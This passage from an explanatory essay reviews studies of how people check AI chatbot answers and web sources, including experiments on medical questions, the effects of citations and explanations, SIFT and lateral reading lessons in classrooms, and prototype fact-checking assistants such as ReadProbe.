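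Investigating the publisher would not have been enough either, because low-quality sites often publish true stories. In the first experiment, excluding stories that the fact-checkers could not settle, at least 55% of the ratings of stories from such sites were of true stories. Searching for the claim raised belief in true stories from these sites by 10.5 points. A reader may need to look up the publisher to decide how far to trust it, and then look for independent reporting to decide whether the particular story is true.

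### Medical questions with and without an AI answer

Experiments on AI answers have mostly used factual questions with a clear right answer. In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions for *I’m Not Sure, But…* (2024). Some people saw AI answers with links, which the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing that July, and others saw no AI answer. Everyone could use any other source.

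| | Saw the AI's answers | Saw no AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| Answers that people said they based on their own internet search | 19.1% | 92.9% |
| Average time per question | 2.13 min | 1.57 min |

People did better and worked faster without the AI. Its answer seems to have replaced a search that would have helped them more. Some people also treated reading a preview as checking the answer. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link matched it.

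The researchers had chosen the questions so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which made its answers much less reliable than those most people get now. The experiment shows that a bad answer can take the place of a good search, but not that people are generally worse off with an AI answer. People also did better when some of the answers expressed doubt. In a third group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and people got 72.8% of the questions right.

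Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran a similar test with 192 people who had a university degree but no medical job. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, and again half were wrong. Participants could open the answer's links or use a Google search panel next to it. The 48 people who saw ordinary answers got 65.7% of the questions right, close to the 63.9% in the earlier experiment. They were right 82.0% of the time when the AI was right and 52.8% when it was wrong.

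This experiment had no group without AI, but combining its results with the first study's allows a rough comparison. People searching alone got 74.2% right in the first study. An AI would have to be right about 73% of the time for its users to do as well. If it were right 90% of the time, its users would get about 79% right, even if they still accepted nearly half of its mistakes. The two studies had different participants and may not have used equally hard questions, so the 73% is only a rough estimate. Still, the calculation shows how a tool can raise people's overall accuracy while they remain poor at catching its errors.

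More checking also did not clearly improve accuracy in the 2026 experiment. Another group saw the answer's reasoning as a diagram, with a score showing how uncertain the AI was about each step. They clicked about 43% fewer links and did about 28% fewer searches than people who saw ordinary answers, but got almost the same share of questions right (64.6%). The groups were too small to rule out a drop in accuracy of several percentage points, and the diagram may have helped in other ways. But if the extra checking had corrected many errors, the gap should have been larger. One participant who described verifying carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right, the share expected from guessing.

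### Sources, explanations and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a later study involving three of the researchers behind the 2024 experiment, tested sources more directly. The researchers showed 308 people answers from ChatGPT-4o and links from Perplexity, all collected in July and August 2024. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. Each participant saw answers with and without an explanation, and with and without three sources.

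| What the AI's answer included | People who were right when the AI was right | People who were right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources helped people reject wrong answers, while explanations made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. Most search-grounded assistants provide both sources and explanations. When people saw both, they rejected wrong answers about as often as when they saw only the answer.

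The benefit of sources depended partly on opening them, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one were right 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who opened none. People decided for themselves whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. Those who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the researchers had found the linked pages relevant and generally accurate. Evidently, people can open a good source and still miss or disbelieve the sentence that contradicts the answer.

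In a smaller study for the same paper, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT-4o. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources, noticed the error and worked out the right answer. The mistake was easy to correct once the participant knew what to look for, because the answer depended on one fact that a source could supply.

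Careful vertical reading, which stays within the answer, can catch some mistakes. One explanation put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but the figures it gave, 213 million out of 430 million, make it about half. People were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations had such a contradiction, and most people accepted those answers anyway.

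Comparisons between chatbots and ordinary search have similar results. *The Decision to Verify* describes a 2025 study by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people researched consumer products with an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. The AI group tended to accept the first answer they received, even on difficult tasks where their accuracy was low. Kim and colleagues cited a 2023 version of this work, so the tool is probably older than the publication date suggests. *The Decision to Verify* also describes two other experiments in which chatbot users did about as well overall as people using a search engine. Such averages can hide errors that users fail to catch on a few questions, because correct answers to most of the others can offset them.

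All of these studies used AI systems that are at least two years old. Newer assistants make fewer mistakes, but that alone would not change the results for wrong answers, since the researchers deliberately showed people many wrong answers. Repeating the studies with current models would be most useful if they used the mistakes those models still make.

### How much agreement between two sources is worth

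People who check an answer often look for a second source that agrees. This agreement should reassure them less if the sources tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two sources each answer 80% of questions correctly. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other any more likely. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 64 (0.8 × 0.8 × 100) and both are wrong on four (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). They give the same wrong answer to two of those four. They therefore agree on 66 questions and are right on 64 of them:

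64 ÷ 66 ≈ 97%.

Agreement between independent sources raises the chance of being right from 80% to 97%. If the second source copies the first, they agree on all 100 questions and are right on 80, so agreement leaves the chance of being right at 80%. The middle column of the table shows the results if the second source copies the first on a random half of the questions and answers the rest independently.

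| Out of 100 questions | Independent | Copies half the time | Always copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the right answer | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| They give different answers | 34 | 17 | 0 |
| Chance of being right when they agree | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| First source's 20 errors that the second source contradicts | 18 | 9 | 0 |

The bottom row is the most useful for someone checking an answer. An independent source contradicts 18 of the first source's 20 errors, while a copy contradicts none. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong sources must agree, so agreement between independent sources is slightly weaker evidence. When they agree, they are right in 64 out of 68 cases, or 94%.

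Aslett and colleagues note that low-quality news sites often copy each other's stories, so several search results that seem to confirm a claim may all come from one article.

### Asking a second chatbot

In *The Decision to Verify*, consulting another AI did not detectably help participants when the first chatbot was wrong. This may be because two chatbots can retrieve the same misleading pages and make the same mistake.

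Different assistants are unlikely to make all the same errors, since their searches draw on different websites. A second chatbot is therefore probably somewhere between the independent source and the copy in the table, but users cannot tell where. The position also depends on the question, because two assistants' answers may be almost independent when many good pages cover the topic, but closely linked when the topic is an obscure rumour that only a few related sites discuss.

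Comparing the two answers' citations is a partial test of whether the answers are independent. If both cite the same page, or news stories based on the same press release, the reader should count them as one source. Different citations are a better sign but do not prove independence, because assistants do not cite many of the pages they find.

Disagreement between two chatbots is useful even when they share many errors, because it shows that at least one is wrong, though not which one. If they give different starting doses for a blood-pressure drug, asking a third and going with the majority could still produce the wrong dose, especially if two of the three drew on the same health website. The drug's official prescribing information would be a better source.

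## Teaching people to check sources, and having the assistant do it

A few hours of lessons can teach students to read laterally, although many fail to do it on a test a few weeks later. Most of this evidence concerns websites and social media posts, not AI answers. Readers can also ask an assistant to investigate sources for them. That takes much less effort, but the assistant may repeat the mistake the check was meant to catch.

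### The four steps of SIFT

Aslett and colleagues told participants only to look for evidence about a story, and searching made false stories more believable. Lessons in lateral reading are more specific about what to look for. In *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (2019), Mike Caulfield describes the four steps of his well-known routine: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media to their original context.

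Before they read or share a page, readers stop and ask whether they know the website and its reputation. If they don't, they go on to the other steps. If they get sidetracked while checking, they stop again to remember what they wanted to know. Someone who only wants to repost a story probably only needs to know that the publication is reputable, while someone doing serious research may have to verify individual claims.

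Investigating the source means spending about a minute finding out who made something before reading or watching it. Caulfield's example is a dairy industry video about the benefits of milk. Viewers need to know who made the video to make sense of what they hear, though its source doesn't prove it wrong.

Readers looking for better coverage drop the original source. If an unfamiliar koala charity announces that koalas are extinct, a reader who cares about koalas but not about the charity can ignore the charity and look for the best reporting, or for what most experts think.

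Tracing means finding the original source of the material. A clip of a fight may leave out how the fight began, and a news story may attribute a finding to a research paper that doesn't contain it.

### Two trials in classrooms

The Digital Polarization Initiative, a project at eleven US colleges and universities, taught an earlier version of Caulfield's routine. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021), which Caulfield co-wrote, tested these lessons in a first-year civics course at a large public university. It compared 136 students who received the lessons with 94 who had the usual civics classes. Each of the four instructors taught both kinds of class, so better teachers are unlikely to explain the result.

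The lessons took six class sessions and came with three homework assignments. Students learned quick techniques, such as adding "Wikipedia" to a search for a publisher's name. They took one test before the lessons and another about two weeks after the last session.

Each test had four items, and students rated how much they trusted each one and explained why. To earn full marks, they had to reach the correct verdict and show evidence of a lateral search. Students could not do well by distrusting everything, because some of the strangest items were accurate, including a report that a school district had armed its students with rocks.

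| Item on the second test | Full marks, students who had the lessons | Full marks, other students |
|---|---|---|
| News story | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Science or health article | 24.3% | 0% |
| Post or video that required checking the evidence or its source | 14.2% | 1.2% |

Students who had the lessons got full marks on an average of 1.07 items out of four, compared with 0.03 for the others. Before the lessons, only 7% of all the students had got full marks on any item. Of those who had the lessons, 39% still did not get full marks on any item.

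Some of this gap may come from better explanations instead of better checking. The markers saw only what students wrote, so a student who searched without mentioning it lost marks. The lessons had taught one group how to describe a search. A student who reached the right verdict without leaving the page could not get full marks either. The gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

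Knowing about the media was not enough to make students check sources. Before the lessons, they correctly answered 74% of questionnaire items about how news and other media work, yet hardly any of them read laterally.

The second trial took place in six high schools in a midwestern US city in spring 2019. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) compared 271 students whose teachers gave six lessons over three months with 228 in ordinary government classes. Students who had the lessons improved significantly more. Their scores doubled but reached only half of the possible points, according to a Stanford article, *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022). They must have started with about a quarter of the points.

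Accounts of this study differ on how classes were assigned to groups. Andrews calls it a randomised experiment, while the abstract describes a matched comparison. If classes were not assigned at random, the groups may have differed in ways other than whether they had the lessons.

In one lesson plan that Wineburg and colleagues published with the study, the teacher first reads the Against Malaria Foundation's website vertically, judging it by its .com address, plain design and prominent requests for money. Students then search for the foundation and learn that it is a well-respected charity. Next, they see a social media post by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. They look him up and find that he sells supplements and has received warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration about illegal claims for his products. Vertical reading would have made students too suspicious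 of the charity and too trusting of the doctor.

At least four of the six test tasks measured skills other than lateral reading, such as recognising sponsored articles or seeing that an anonymous photograph is weak evidence. The doubled scores therefore do not mean that students read laterally twice as often.

An online version reached many more students. *College students are bombarded by misinformation*, from DIG, the successor to Wineburg's Stanford group, describes six online modules that DIG helped design. They took 150 minutes in total and were part of a government course at Georgia State University. Among 3,488 students, scores rose by 18% between the start and end of the semester. DIG reports no comparison group, so the rest of the course, or taking a similar test twice, may account for part of the rise.

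Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of lessons on judging sources, 14 of them on lateral reading. Lateral reading lessons improved scores by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had these lessons would outscore about 71% of those who had not. The results varied widely between studies, and a new study could plausibly find anything from a modest negative effect to a very large positive one.

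Fendt and colleagues conclude that lateral reading works better than older approaches, such as teaching students to compare several documents. The evidence is fairly weak, because its advantage over the older approaches combined would not pass the usual 5% threshold (p = .093). Across all the approaches, lessons improved how students searched by 0.51 standard deviations but their judgements of credibility by only 0.29. Students seem to learn to look for information about a source more easily than they learn to judge it correctly.

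### Do students keep checking after the lessons?

The best evidence on whether the gains last comes from CTRL-F, a Canadian programme that teaches lateral reading in middle and high schools. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) studied 2,278 of its students. CTRL-F's *The Evidence* reports that the use of lateral reading rose from 11% before the programme to 59% a week after it, and had not declined six weeks later.

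Only 994 of the students took a delayed test, and they may have had the most enthusiastic teachers. Six weeks is also a short delay for testing a skill that people are meant to use for life. Fendt and colleagues name only three studies with any delayed test, and those three don't include the 2021 civics trial or the district-wide trial.

There is even less evidence that students use the skill when nobody asks them to. In the civics trial's test, the researchers asked students directly how much they trusted each item. They also labelled each item by type, and a label such as "fake news" is a strong hint to check. They did not follow students outside the course.

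To settle the question, researchers would need browsing records from before and after a course, like those Chapekis and colleagues used to count clicks on Google. Asking students about their habits would not be enough. Before the lessons, students in the civics trial said they used lateral reading between "sometimes" and "often" when looking up information for school, but almost none of them did so on the test. Students who later got full marks on at least one item had reported beforehand that they read laterally about as often as classmates who never got full marks.

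### Adapting the lessons to chatbot answers

In Mah's one-hour Stanford lesson, students research a topic by lateral reading, judge whether AI responses are accurate, and learn how to prompt an AI for better information. The lesson defines lateral reading as comparing a source with outside sources. Comparison suits chatbot answers because they have no ordinary publisher to look up.

The University of Geneva's *Assess GenAI output using "lateral reading"*, adapted from material by the University of Maryland, gives students a fuller procedure. They first split the answer into specific claims they can search for. Then they open a new tab and look up one claim, using a search engine for facts and a library catalogue or Google Scholar for references. They also check whether the chatbot has put real information in the wrong place, for example by crediting an invented article to a real author.

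Next, students consider what assumptions are in their prompt and in the AI's answer, and who might see the subject differently. They decide what is true, misleading or false, and repeat the process for every claim.

This is thorough enough for academic work but too slow for most everyday questions. The average AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' audit contained 13 claims, so checking each for one minute would take 13 minutes. Caulfield's first step, stopping to think about how they will use the answer, lets readers check only the claims that matter. A parent who asks about a child's bumped head needs to know whether to keep the child awake, and can probably skip a sentence about how common such injuries are.

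The guide also tells students to look for "supporting pieces of information". This is risky because someone who searches for support for an "engineered famine" will find it on the unreliable sites that use the phrase. Caulfield's instruction to find better coverage is safer, since it sends readers to good sources whether or not those sources support the claim.

Applied to a cited answer, the steps of SIFT can catch different faults.

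| Step | What the reader does with a cited answer | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Decides which claims matter before acting on them | That a claim is too important to accept unchecked |
| Investigate the source | Looks up who publishes the cited page | An unreliable publisher |
| Find better coverage | Searches for the claim outside the assistant | A false claim, whatever the citation says |
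| Trace the claim | Opens the cited page and looks for the claim | A citation that does not support it |

The classroom trials do not show how well the training works for chatbot answers. Fendt and colleagues searched for studies published before March 2025, and none of those they included used large language models. Students who have practised on websites may look up the publisher of a cited page without opening the page to see whether it contains the claim. A trial with AI answers should therefore include both unreliable sources and citations that don't support the claim, and score them separately.

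### When there is no single author to investigate

Laflen (2026), in *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, argues that vertical reading can never be enough to evaluate AI-written text. As an example, she asked Google's Gemini to write a short paper, using real sources, arguing that people should stop building stairs because they are dangerous. The paper had a clear thesis, tidy paragraphs and three references from respected organisations.

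Only one of the references, a World Health Organization report on disability, existed as cited. A reader would have had to open it to find out that it did not call for getting rid of stairs.

The one-sided argument came from Laflen's own prompt. Unlike a website's reader, a chatbot's user partly decides which position the text will take, often without noticing. The Geneva guide's question about the prompt is therefore a useful addition to lateral reading. Someone who asks why a treatment works has already assumed that it does, and could ask instead whether it works.

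Laflen also had students in a technical writing course check ChatGPT's definitions of terms about electronic waste. They looked up which version of ChatGPT they had used, what its training data included and when the company had last updated it, and compared its definition with three to five others online. Most of the definitions were accurate, but one student, who did not know the subject, found that ChatGPT had confused "end of use", when an owner stops using a device, with "end of life".

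The student caught this mistake by comparing ChatGPT's answer with other definitions. Knowing how ChatGPT was trained could at most have warned the student that a recent term might be missing. The exercise shows that a novice can catch an error this way, but Laflen had no comparison group and did not measure how many errors students missed.

In a postscript to their book *Verified*, quoted by Oregon State University, Caulfield and Wineburg argue that readers need context even more "when the prose on the other side is crafted by a convincing machine". This is reasonable because good writing is weaker evidence of its author's knowledge once anyone can generate it. But a website's publisher often has a reputation that applies to the whole site, while an assistant can draw one sentence from a hospital and the next from a supplement shop, so readers may have to judge each sentence separately.

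### Assistants that investigate sources

If few people check sources themselves, software could do some of the checking. *ReadProbe* (Zhang and Pradeep, 2023) describes an early prototype from the University of Waterloo in Canada. Zhang and Pradeep built it partly because earlier research had found that many readers are poor at wording searches and choosing among the results.

A user pastes in a claim or an article of up to 2,000 words. A language model writes five questions that the text raises but does not answer, and the program searches Bing for each one. It takes the top three results and, in the version built on ChatGPT, selects the two passages from each page that best match the question. The model then writes an answer of up to 100 words with citations.

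Zhang and Pradeep demonstrated ReadProbe on a post claiming that vaccines insert microchips and harm young people. The tool's questions covered death rates, microchips, how mRNA vaccines work and future vaccines for cancer and heart disease. Someone who reads the answers gets information from outside the post without having to think of what to search for.

ReadProbe's published instructions require the model to cite every page it retrieves at least once, but not to find out who wrote the original text or judge whether those pages are reliable. A poor source could therefore be cited in the answer. This makes ReadProbe closer to Caulfield's third step, finding better coverage, than to investigating the source. Its output is also AI-generated answers with citations, which may have the same faults as any others.

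Users in a small pilot were very positive about the tool, but Zhang and Pradeep acknowledge that it needs a large study with a control group. Users gave feedback by pressing a button when they liked an answer, so the feedback cannot show whether the answers were right.

Caulfield has since written long prompts that make general-purpose chatbots investigate claims. The first worked best with a paid version of Anthropic's Claude, according to his *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released*. He then shortened it to make a free tool for ChatGPT, which he describes in *Deep Background GPT Released*. Users can ask this tool to search again, and it reports whether the new search changed its first assessment or only reinforced it. They can also ask for a "context report" that summarizes its findings.

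According to AACE's *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*, an interview with Caulfield, chatbots using the Deep Background prompt reach better conclusions, invent less and present conflicting views more systematically. These claims rest on Caulfield's own testing. He knows the subject well, but he designed the prompt and chose how to test it, so an independent comparison would be much stronger evidence. It should use current models, which may need less instruction than the 2025 models he wrote the prompts for.

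In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield describes moving from building prompts to teaching people how to use AI. Anapoly Notebook's *Get it in, track it down, follow up* summarizes his simpler routine. Users put the claim to an AI that can search the web, without worrying about the wording. They then trace one claim from the reply to a real source, and follow up.

Tracing one claim to its source is quick enough to become a habit, but it is a weak test of a whole answer. If one of 13 claims is unsupported, a reader who checks one at random has about an 8% chance of finding it. Spending that minute on the claim that matters most is better than picking one at random.

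### When to leave the check to an assistant

The best argument for having the assistant check sources is that most answers otherwise go unchecked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If readers check between 1% and 3% of the answers, about as often as people opened citations in the two browsing studies of AI Overviews, and catch 80% of the errors in those, they find at most two or three of the 100 errors. An assistant that checked every answer would find 40 even if it caught only 40% of the errors. It would also raise false alarms, 18 of them if it wrongly disputed 2% of the 900 correct answers.

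But a reader who would have checked all 1,000 answers carefully would have found 80 errors, and would find only half as many by relying on the assistant. Delegation therefore makes most sense for answers that nobody would otherwise check, and least sense for a drug dose someone was about to look up in the official prescribing information.

The evidence is strongest for simple checks. Rao and colleagues showed that models can already test their own links. Comparing a claim with a cited page is harder, but when an AI model did this in Xu and colleagues' audit, its judgments rarely differed from those of human checkers. An assistant could run a similar comparison before showing an answer and warn readers about claims that its sources don't support.

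Having a second assistant judge whether a claim is true is less promising, because it can make the same errors as the first. That may be why a second AI did not detectably help participants in *The Decision to Verify* when the chatbot was wrong. Longer investigations are not necessarily more reliable either, since the research agents in Onweller and colleagues' study cited less accurately when they took more steps. Neither study tested a tool designed to investigate publishers, so a well-designed one might do better.

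A second objection is that the user does not see how the assistant chose its sources. One of Wineburg and McGrew's fact checkers skipped the top three search results, all of them connected with the organisation behind the California lawsuit. A tool that always reads the top three results, as ReadProbe does, would have used those pages. A better tool might recognise the connection, but a user who sees only its summary could not tell whether it had. If the tool also listed the pages it rejected and its reasons, the user could judge this more easily.

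People may also lose the habit of checking sources themselves, though the evidence for this is indirect. In the 2021 civics trial, students who attempted more homework did better on the final test, which suggests that practice helps, although diligent students may have done better anyway. Longer lateral reading courses also had larger effects in Fendt and colleagues' analysis. Neither result shows that people who already have the skill lose it when an assistant checks sources for them.

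Most people may have little source-checking skill to lose, since 93% of the students in that trial did not get full marks on any item before the lessons. The risk is greater for students who are still learning. A teacher could reduce it by having them investigate a source themselves before comparing their findings with the assistant's. To find out whether this works, researchers could let some classes use an assistant during the lessons and have others work without one, then test everyone without it several months later.
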